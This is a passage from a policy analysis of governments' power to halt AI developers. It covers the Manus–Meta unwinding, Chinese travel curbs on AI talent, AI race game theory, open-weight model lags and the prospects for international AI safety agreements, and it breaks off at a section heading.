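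China's experience is a reason not to judge the June order's effect on investors too soon. Chinese technology shares were at a record high more than three months after regulators stopped Ant's listing, and the intervention seemed to have done no lasting harm. Over the next year, investors saw one intervention after another and came to expect more. Anthropic listed five months after the June order, while the US government was still deciding how far it would control new models. If the government withdraws several more models without clear reasons, investors may come to see the first order quite differently.

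### Why dependence on AI spending makes a halt more costly

An order that withdraws a model for a few weeks has almost no effect on data centre construction, but one that stops training for a year would threaten it, because developers are buying so much computing power to train better models and sell them. The effects would spread to chipmakers, cloud providers, electricity companies and builders.

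These industries now support a noticeable part of the American economy. Goldman Sachs estimates that employment in construction tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Total US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, so a president who halted AI development now would put those jobs at risk when hiring is already weak. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. He cautioned that other parts of the economy would have grown faster without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. A halt would free some money and electricity for other uses, but probably not quickly enough to help the politicians who ordered it.

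Large companies also depend on each other. Anthropic's suppliers, for example, are counting on its enormous compute commitments. Fortune reported in June that more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter came from its investment in Anthropic. A fall in one developer's value can therefore reduce the profits of a company that millions of people own through pension funds. Now that Anthropic itself is listed, ordinary savers can also lose money on it directly and watch its price every day.

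Stopping developers will probably keep getting politically harder as long as this spending grows, which is a reason to act early. Beijing faced a milder version of this problem when it eased its campaign against platform companies, most likely because growth had slowed.

Governments can influence the cost of a restriction by how clearly they set its terms. Alibaba's shares fell when officials opened an investigation with no clear limit and rose when they announced a record fine, because investors then knew the terms. A halt with published conditions and a fixed review date would probably do less financial damage than an equally long one that officials could extend at will. It would still be expensive, because developers would lose the revenue from models they were not allowed to build.

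## Effects on researchers and on where companies locate

Researchers and founders who fear sudden government orders can move abroad, choose a field that officials leave alone, or do what they think officials want before anyone orders it. After China issued antitrust guidelines, for example, founders avoided business models like those of the big platforms. Governments that fear losing people and technology then restrict departures. These restrictions can backfire because people who expect them have a reason to leave before they take effect.

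### How Manus left China

Manus sells an AI agent that can write code, research markets and prepare budgets. It builds on Western models rather than training its own, according to Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, set up in April 2022, developed the early version, according to a legal analysis published by Chambers. The founders added a Singapore company in about 2023 and released Manus by invitation in March 2025. That spring the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment.

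In the summer of 2025 Manus shut its Chinese offices and moved its headquarters to Singapore. The Star's opinion column *Manus AI’s ‘de-China’ playbook is a trap* (2025) says that its three co-founders left China and that it reportedly eliminated all its jobs there. Press reports that Chambers cites say most of the Chinese staff moved to Singapore. Crellin explains that the move let Manus avoid both American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on transferring intellectual property and capital abroad.

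By December 2025 Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced its sale to Meta for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

### How Beijing cancelled the sale

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the sale complied with rules on exports, data and overseas investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

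It is unclear whether this was a formal exit ban, an order forbidding a person to leave the country, but either way the founders had little reason to risk trying to leave. Chambers notes that the Wall Street Journal described it as guidance and that the commerce ministry said on 2 April it was not aware of the matter.

On 27 April the commission's security review office prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it. The office gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal against such a decision. Meta maintained that the purchase had been lawful.

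Undoing the deal took another four months. At the start of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and told its own employees to move their projects off Manus, as Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. Manus's founders were then trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG, all major shareholders before the sale, eventually paid Meta $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

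Manus announced on 11 August that it would delete data that some users had created since the sale, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). It became independent again on 1 September, with its founders in charge. Manus did not say in its announcement whether the founders were free to travel. In June it was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

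Meta apparently got back roughly what it had paid for Manus. But it had owned Manus for five months before it separated the two companies' systems, and a government order can't remove the knowledge Meta's engineers gained.

### What gave Beijing power over a company in Singapore

Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China. The review office described the deal as an acquisition of the "Manus project" rather than of shares in a Singapore company. Chambers infers that officials treated the research in Beijing, the move and the sale as one matter, so relocating did not end China's authority. The law firm Dechert also advises in *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) that "China-shedding" will not by itself exempt a deal from review. This reading is plausible, but the office has never explained how strong a company's connection to China must be for the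 review to apply.

An American buyer and a Singaporean company probably obeyed Beijing because of its practical leverage rather than a legal theory. Two founders were in China and could not leave. The investors who bought the company back have large interests there. China blocks Meta's apps, but Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from Chinese customers, mostly businesses advertising to people abroad. Which of these mattered most isn't publicly known. Singapore did not resist, and according to Caixin, its officials said that nobody had broken local law and that they respected other countries' security concerns.

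The founders had also gone to Beijing when officials summoned them. If they had stayed in Singapore, Beijing could still have put pressure on Meta and the investors, but it would have had less leverage over the founders. Other founders may now ignore such a summons. The case is good evidence that Beijing can put pressure on a company whose founders, investors and buyer all have something to lose in China, but much weaker evidence that it can do so once a company has cut those ties.

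The United States has also disregarded a company's legal address. ByteDance is registered in the Cayman Islands, but in 2020 American officials ordered it to sell TikTok's US business, and in 2024 Congress passed a law to force a sale. A joint venture took over in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping less than 20%. Moving its headquarters would not have helped ByteDance, because it stood to lose access to roughly 170 million American users. The dispute lasted more than five years, compared with about eight months for Manus, partly because TikTok could fight in court.

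### Chinese restrictions on leaving

Beijing has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. It has now extended these controls to AI specialists at private companies.

| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Officials advise leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States | Press report |
| By May 2026 | Selected people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, need approval to travel abroad | Anonymous sources |
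| July 2026 | Investors may not use staff postings abroad to transfer controlled technology without permission | Published regulation |
| 15 September 2026 | Officials may impose exit bans on people who break technology-control rules | Published regulation |
| Late September 2026 | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also need approval | Anonymous sources |

Officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just for their seniority or employer, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*. Some engineers already had to report their trips but didn't need permission. The extension to relatives covers even short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a later Bloomberg report. The approval system probably exists, since Bloomberg's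 sources described it in detail twice, four months apart. But nobody outside the government knows how many people it covers or how often officials refuse permission.

The September regulation may restrict fewer people than the unpublished approval system. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), officials can bar anyone from leaving who has broken export-control or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. This provision would not apply to a researcher who has broken no rule and wants a job abroad. Exit bans for certain other offences last between six months and three years, but the regulation sets no time limit for bans under this provision. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

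Chinese officials presented the regulation mainly as a way to protect travellers, manage foreigners' entry and regulate travel agents and other intermediaries, according to the lawyers Song and Guan. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders will learn only from actual cases how Beijing uses its "wide remit" (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

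The July regulation addresses whether moving a team abroad can count as exporting technology, a question the Manus sale had raised. Companies can no longer get around export restrictions by sending engineers abroad, training people there or giving technical help remotely, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*. The sale, which some observers connect with the regulation, can at most have hastened it or made it stricter, because officials spent more than a year drafting the regulation and had put it on their 2025 legislative agenda.

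Beijing is also making it harder to move a company's ownership abroad. Under the July regulation, officials can order investors to sell overseas holdings on security grounds, The Jerusalem Post reported. The securities regulator is pushing companies that want to list in Hong Kong to do so directly rather than through an offshore parent, according to the law firm Withers.

Bloomberg suggested that these restrictions may make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff, and that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers. The second effect is a prediction rather than a measured outflow, but it seems likely because officials can only list people whose importance they have noticed, and a doctoral student can leave before then.

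### Foreign staff in American laboratories

An order like the one in June 2026 forces a laboratory to divide its teams by immigration status, because the deemed-export rule covers foreign staff who are not permanent residents. Researchers who share an office may have different access to a model, its weights and any internal tools that run on it.

Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could lock out some of the people needed to fix the problem that worries the government. He thought American developers would find it very difficult to recruit foreign talent if the controls lasted. Anthropic's foreign staff soon regained access to Mythos, so the order did not test this prediction.

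Judging by the best figures, a lasting rule could do serious damage. MacroPolo, the research group that studied Chinese venture capital, also counted authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Lawfare reports that about 70% of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad, and that non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields. In June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named 11 researchers who were joining the company's new superintelligence laboratory. All were immigrants and seven came from China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

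None of these figures measures the share of laboratory staff who would need a licence. Many immigrants have become citizens or permanent residents, so the share is probably well below 70%. It is likely to be highest among recent recruits, especially those from China and India, whose citizens often wait years for permanent residence because of country quotas.

Chinese researchers who had already settled in the United States mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. But it saw signs, in more limited data, that a larger share of talented Chinese researchers now stay in China from the start.

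Both trends began before the June order, so neither is evidence of its effect. The effect of such a short order would be hard to find in annual visa or university figures, and other policies would obscure it. In September 2025, for example, the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. The argument that the order will drive researchers away therefore depends on prediction.

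An earlier American rule shows how quickly controls based on nationality can affect people's work. In October 2022 the United States required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to produce advanced chips in China. Within days the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had become an American citizen while working in Silicon Valley, but by 2025 he had returned to Chinese citizenship. This is one case, and his motives may have been mixed, but it shows that a rule based on nationality can push an expert towards the country it is meant to restrain.

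### Where people went after the platform campaign

The evidence on where staff went after China's platform campaign is mostly anecdotal. The largest known dismissals were in tutoring. Yu Minhong, the founder of New Oriental, said his company had dismissed 60,000 people in 2021. Some of its remaining teachers became well known for selling farm produce on livestreams, work unrelated to AI or chips.

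Some prominent people moved from the consumer internet into AI. In 2023, Wang Xiaochuan, who had built the search engine Sogou, founded the AI company Baichuan, and Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, started another. Both did so within months of ChatGPT's release, when regulators were already easing the campaign, so the new opportunity explains their choice at least as well as fear of regulators does. Jobs probably followed venture capital into chips and business software, but investment totals cannot show whether the new companies hired engineers the platforms had dismissed.

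A few companies moved their headquarters out of China. The fashion retailer Shein moved its headquarters from Nanjing to Singapore, and PDD, which owns the shopping site Temu, moved its official head office from Shanghai to Dublin in 2023. Both depend heavily on staff and suppliers in China, so Chinese officials can still put pressure on them.

### Whether a frontier developer could leave

Manus could move in a few months because it had about a hundred employees and ran on other companies' models. A frontier developer would have to replace its data centres or keep renting them in the country it was trying to leave. Building comparable capacity elsewhere would take years, and few countries have enough electricity and access to enough chips.

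An American developer that moved abroad would not escape American export controls, because they apply to advanced chips almost everywhere. If those controls also covered model weights, the company would need a licence to send its models to its new headquarters. Its investors and many of its largest customers would still be in the United States. Chinese developers already do much of their frontier training on rented computers abroad, so they are less tied to domestic data centres. But their founders and staff mostly live in China, where officials can stop them from leaving.

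Researchers can move much more easily than data centres, and they take their knowledge of training methods with them. If a government banned large training runs for several years, some researchers would probably move to countries where they were still legal. The United States would find it harder than China to stop them. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court treated the right to travel as part of the liberty that the Constitution protects, though the government can still restrict what technology people take or share abroad.

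Researchers who emigrate would still need compute. The United States could limit what they achieve by refusing chips to their host countries, though this would become less effective as training methods improve.

Being able to leave therefore does little to protect a frontier developer from an abrupt constraint, because relocating takes too long. It matters more when a restriction lasts years, since researchers would have time to leave and investors could pay for data centres elsewhere. Beijing's travel rules suggest that it takes the risk of departures seriously, even though China's leading developers have so far stayed.

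## How the power to stop companies changes the incentives in an AI race

A government that can stop companies can end a race among its own developers, but not one with a foreign rival. Whether this power slows an international race depends largely on how much governments can see of each other's work and how far ahead the leader is.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

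Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When µ is large, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and that victory is now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

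s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise more teams or more enmity mean less safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
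| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival takes more risk. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

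The race in this model has one finish line, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and can correct some mistakes between releases. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed continuously. Both race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or slowing down together can be stable. Faster progress in safety research favours slowing down, but a race is still possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI development.

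According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for the two companies to keep slowing down together, because each needs to see whether the other is keeping to the agreement. The finding that information is dangerous applies to a different situation, in which teams cannot restrain each other and race harder when they know the contest is close.

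### Adding a government

The model by Armstrong and colleagues has no government, but it is simple to add one that sets a minimum level of safety. Take two companies with µ = 1 and e = 1 that know nothing about their capabilities. Without a government, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If the government requires 0.9, both choose 0.9, because going lower is illegal and going higher would help the competitor. The risk falls to 10%. Each company still has an even chance of winning, and its chance of building a successful AI rises from 25% to 45%. Both are better off, which may be one reason executives ask for legal limits they would not adopt alone.

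Even imperfect enforcement can remove the extra income a company gains by skimping on safety. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which a team that ignores safety works faster and wins a larger share of the market, but earns nothing from its products in any round when it is caught. If skimping doubles the team's speed, a 50% chance of being caught is enough to cancel the extra income. The team may still skimp to win the prize for finishing first.

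Now suppose that one of the two teams is abroad and the government requires complete safety from the other. The foreign team's best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, which gives it a two-in-three chance of winning. The government would then do better by lowering its requirement to about 0.7. The foreign team would respond, and the two sides would keep adjusting until both safety levels were back down to 0.5.

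One-sided restraint still reduces the danger in this example. While the government keeps restraining its own team, the risk of disaster is only 12%, because the foreign team does not have to skimp much on safety to beat a slow opponent. The restrained team's chance of success rises slightly, from 25% to 33%. But the foreign team's chance of success more than doubles, from 25% to 54%, and a government that fears foreign success more than a disaster would choose to race.

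### Two governments

A simpler game shows when the power to stop companies helps. Two governments, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by racing. If B holds back, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true of B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

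Much depends on the value of 0 for restraining alone. Someone who thinks losing the race would be catastrophic will accept that value, but someone who mainly fears a disaster might set it above 2, as the previous example implies. They would then want their government to hold back even if the other government raced.

A government that cannot stop its companies cannot choose restraint (the top row), so its promises to do so are not credible. If only one government has this power, it will not use it, because restraining its companies alone brings a payoff of 0. If both have it, each can restrain its companies on condition that the other does the same.

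Suppose B cheats, and A discovers this and resumes development after a fraction f of the agreed period. B gets 4 until then and 2 afterwards, or 2 + 2f on average. If f is below one half, this is less than the 3 B would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, the power to stop companies supports restraint if both governments have it and each can detect cheating and restart development before half the period has passed.

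The payoffs also change if governments come to think that racing is dangerous even for the winner. Racing alone might then be worth 2.5 instead of 4, and each government would prefer to restrain its companies as long as the other did. It would also remain stable for both to race, so they would still need to trust each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of this kind. If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%. Between 52% and 92%, it is also stable for both to be safe. These thresholds depend on the game's payoffs and are not estimates for real AI, but they show that a race can continue at risks few people would knowingly accept.

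### How long the leader can afford to stop

A country that halts development while a rival continues loses about a day of its lead every day, if the rival keeps up its usual pace. Restraint is therefore safe for the leader if:

time to detect cheating + time to restart < lead

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, first matched Kimi's score on a benchmark index. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

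If the United States stopped all frontier development for 18 days, which is how long the controls on Anthropic's models lasted, it would lose about a fifth of a 93-day lead. The June 2026 order shortened the lead by much less because it halted only access to the models, and Anthropic could keep training.

Other estimates of the gap are larger. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. The table assumes that restarting would take 30 days.

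| Estimate | Lead | Share used by an 18-day halt | Time left to detect cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 19% | 63 days |
| Epoch AI, average for 2026 | About 122 days | 15% | 92 days |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 243 days | 7% | 213 days |

The choice of test explains some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, probably in part because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. The gap may also be wider for dangerous abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro's predecessor performed significantly below the latest frontier models.

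All these figures compare released models, but the race depends on what developers have in their laboratories. Fable 5.1 came out 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1's abilities 60 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had K3.1 Pro's 30 days before publishing the weights, the real gap would be 94 days. If Moonshot had waited longer than Anthropic, the real gap would be shorter than 64 days. Outsiders do not know either delay, so a government that relied on the public figure could easily misjudge how long it could stop its companies without losing their lead.

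Using up the lead may also make later development less careful. In Armstrong's model, a leader takes more risks when its lead is smaller, and the race experiment's main finding was that falling behind leads to unsafe choices. The timing condition also protects only the country that is ahead. China would enter a joint halt already behind and would fall further behind if the United States cheated.

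### What Chinese developers gained while Fable was offline

Within days of the June order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that is particularly good at coding. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). The company told potential customers that frontier AI should not "be subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". Shen (2026) also described the shutdown as an opening for Chinese competitors in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*.

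The best usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models. Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, there in the last week of June, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. That total was more than twice as high as at the end of May and 78% higher than the total for American models.

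Not much of that growth can be due to the shutdown. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) broke OpenRouter's traffic down by developer, counting only the text that users sent to the models:

| Share of traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
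| Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 37.9% | 43.1% | 37.0% |

Anthropic's share of the traffic fell 3.1 percentage points from the week of Fable's launch, but only 1.5 points from the week before it. DeepSeek and Google lost more over the month, though no government had acted against them. The five Chinese developers together had 67% of the traffic at the start of June and 66% at the end, so GLM seems to have won users mainly from other Chinese models. GLM's rise was also smaller than it looks in the table, because an older GLM model already had almost 2% of the traffic, judging by the study's daily figures.

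GLM-5.2 was new and cost about a tenth as much as Fable, so it would have attracted users even if Fable had stayed online. American companies had begun moving to Chinese models to save money. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said that cheaper models and other measures had cut its AI spending nearly in half. Fable was back online by July, but the five most-used models on OpenRouter that month were all Chinese, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

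Z.ai's shares lost some of their gains in July, falling 40% in two days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's total revenue kept growing in the following quarter. OpenRouter's customers are mostly engineers who can switch models easily, so they probably reacted more strongly than large companies with long contracts.

A company can also win customers without catching up technically. Z.ai must have trained most of GLM-5.2 before the order, and 18 days of extra sales could not have paid for a much better model. The shutdown may even have slowed Chinese developers slightly. Fortune reported that in July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of covertly using Fable's output to build K3. Beijing calls such accusations groundless. Fable had been open to the public for less than three weeks in total before K3's launch, so Moonshot would have had to work fast. But if Chinese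 developers do learn from American models, withdrawing a model makes it harder to copy, even though its developer loses customers.

The longer-term effect may be greater. The R Street Institute argues that the order showed other countries the risk of depending on American AI and gave them a reason to build their own. In Armstrong's model, this would add teams to the race. But South Korea and others were already paying for national models, so the order strengthened an existing policy.

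### Is racing a political choice?

The cases show that governments can stop companies, so it is largely true that a race between companies in one country continues only because their government lets it. Washington took Fable offline in an evening and could probably impose at least a short halt on every American developer.

The current US government has instead chosen a voluntary accord, which six large technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It relies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Unlike the legal minimum in the model, voluntary controls still let each company gain by doing less than the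 others. Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had also turned down cooperation with China, which American law cannot reach.

Technology companies have encouraged governments to see the race as unavoidable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes how these companies used competition with China to argue against antitrust and privacy rules. In 2019 Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, warned that Chinese companies did not face similar scrutiny. Within two years, the Chinese government had stopped Ant's listing and fined Alibaba.

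A self-serving argument can still be correct. In the two-government game, racing is each government's best response if it cannot verify what the other is doing. One government can choose to end its domestic race, but ending the international race takes at least two, so it is fair to call that race a "political choice" only if this means a joint choice.

### Would Beijing accept large losses to restrain AI?

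The platform campaign is weak evidence that Beijing would accept large losses to restrain AI. Officials did not agree in advance to the losses that followed, they acted against businesses they considered dispensable, and they eased the campaign when growth slowed.

Beijing's treatment of AI itself is better evidence. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Scholars objected and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version in July adopted many of their suggestions, according to the Carnegie Endowment. This fits Beijing's habit of loosening control when it believes it is behind.

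Chinese leaders take the dangers of AI more seriously than they once did. Xi Jinping has told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks, and 16 Chinese companies have made safety commitments similar to those foreign developers made in Seoul in 2024. So far, neither the warning nor the commitments have required China to give up much.

Beijing has accepted one real loss in AI by holding back Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese chipmakers. This shows that Chinese leaders can tolerate such losses for a strategic purpose, but it gives little reason to expect them to do so just to slow down, unless they come to see a particular system as a threat to their own rule.

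### Will governments use the power to win?

A government that can stop its AI companies can also merge them, direct their research and keep their work from foreigners. Barnett and Scher compare four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI, and rate the risks of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful political order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
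| The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments mostly leave companies alone | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour a halt. But the second scenario is still a useful warning, because a US national project would need much of the same control over chips, model weights and laboratories as a halt.

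In Armstrong's model, merging the American companies into one project could make the race safer or leave much of the danger in place. Suppose that four American companies and one Chinese company are racing, that the hostility between teams, e, is 0.5, and that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. The risk of disaster is 60%. Merging the American companies leaves two teams and reduces the risk to zero. But if the merger also makes the two countries more hostile, so that e rises to 1, the risk is 50%.

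Governments have so far used their power over AI companies mostly to gain or protect an advantage. The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use. China restricts travel by AI specialists and forced Meta to give up Manus. Even the June order, which officials justified on security grounds, formally restricted only foreigners, so it looked more like an attempt to keep a technology from rivals than to slow it down.

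American officials have also accepted some competitive losses. Anthropic and OpenAI both lost sales when the government held back their models, and the R Street Institute argues that the United States cannot win the race by subjecting its leading laboratories to "the political whims of the executive branch". Officials probably would not have taken the country's best model away from American customers for 18 days if winning had been their only aim. They seem willing to delay a product over a specific danger, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has yet ordered its developers to slow their research.

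## What it implies for international agreements on AI safety

An agreement to restrain AI development would probably fail unless governments can make their own developers comply, rivals can verify this, and everyone has lasting reasons to keep to it. The cases in which governments restrained technology companies bear mostly on the first condition.

### What the cases show about each condition

The United States and China can both stop a company's product or share sale within days. A serious agreement would require them to order developers to stop training, which neither has yet done. A long American halt would almost certainly need an act of Congress. Beijing faces fewer legal obstacles but depends on local officials to carry out its orders. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Leaders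 judged this way have good reason to overlook a local data centre that breaks an international limit.

Export controls offer some indirect evidence that compliance with an AI agreement would be hard to check from a distance. American officials badly wanted to know how many AI chips smugglers were taking into China, yet outside estimates for 2024 differed more than tenfold. Counting a rival's chips would be much easier with inspectors inside the country, but no government has yet agreed to admit them for AI.

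The cases are least encouraging about whether governments would have reason to keep an agreement, because governments have mostly used their power over AI companies to gain or protect an advantage. Many Americans who worry about AI also want their country to stay in front. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. Beijing would gain little from an agreement that kept it permanently in second place, and Washington is reluctant to give up its lead. An agreement will attract both only if they come to fear the technology more than they fear each other, or if one offers the other something else in return, such as access to chips.

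### Does using the power make promises more believable?

Before June 2026, a Chinese negotiator could reasonably have doubted that an American president could restrain the country's AI companies. No statute clearly gave him that power, and the companies had money, lawyers and allies in Congress. The June order removed some of that doubt. It also deprived American customers of the country's best model for 18 days. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal, because a government that was only pretending would be unlikely to accept the harm. China's platform campaign sent a similar signal about Beijing.

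However, a government that restrains a company by letter can lift the restraint the same way. The United States ended its ban on ZTE after 89 days, reversed its restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip after three months and lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in under three weeks. A rival government deciding whether to hold back its own developers needs to know that the other side's restraint will last, and these cases suggest that it won't.

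Economists have found the same problem in government borrowing. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argued that English kings struggled to borrow because nobody could stop them from defaulting. After the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament control over taxes and spending, lenders trusted the state more, and its debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. Historians dispute how much of this was due to Parliament, since England was also at war and needed the money. But the reasoning applies to AI agreements, where a president who can do anything to a company overnight can make credible threats more easily than credible promises.

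Chinese participants at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted the United States would honour an agreement. One precedent for their doubt is the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018, three years after agreeing to it, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Chinese policy is not much more stable, as investors found between 2020 and 2023.

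A statute would help with part of this problem. In 2017 Congress passed a law requiring the president to let it review any significant easing of sanctions on Russia, and Congress could protect limits on AI training in the same way. But a statute still depends on officials to enforce it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and President Trump then put off enforcing it for about a year. A Chinese statute would reassure Washington even less, because the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the courts.

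Outside inspectors can warn other countries when a government breaks its promise, though they can't force it to comply. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, so its rivals had almost four years to respond. A country would have far less time to respond to a broken AI agreement, since the American lead is only a matter of months. Inspections would therefore have to be almost continuous, and each side would have to be able to restart its own development quickly. Even a volatile government might then be an acceptable partner, because the other side would not lose much by trusting it for a few weeks at a time.

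### The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose

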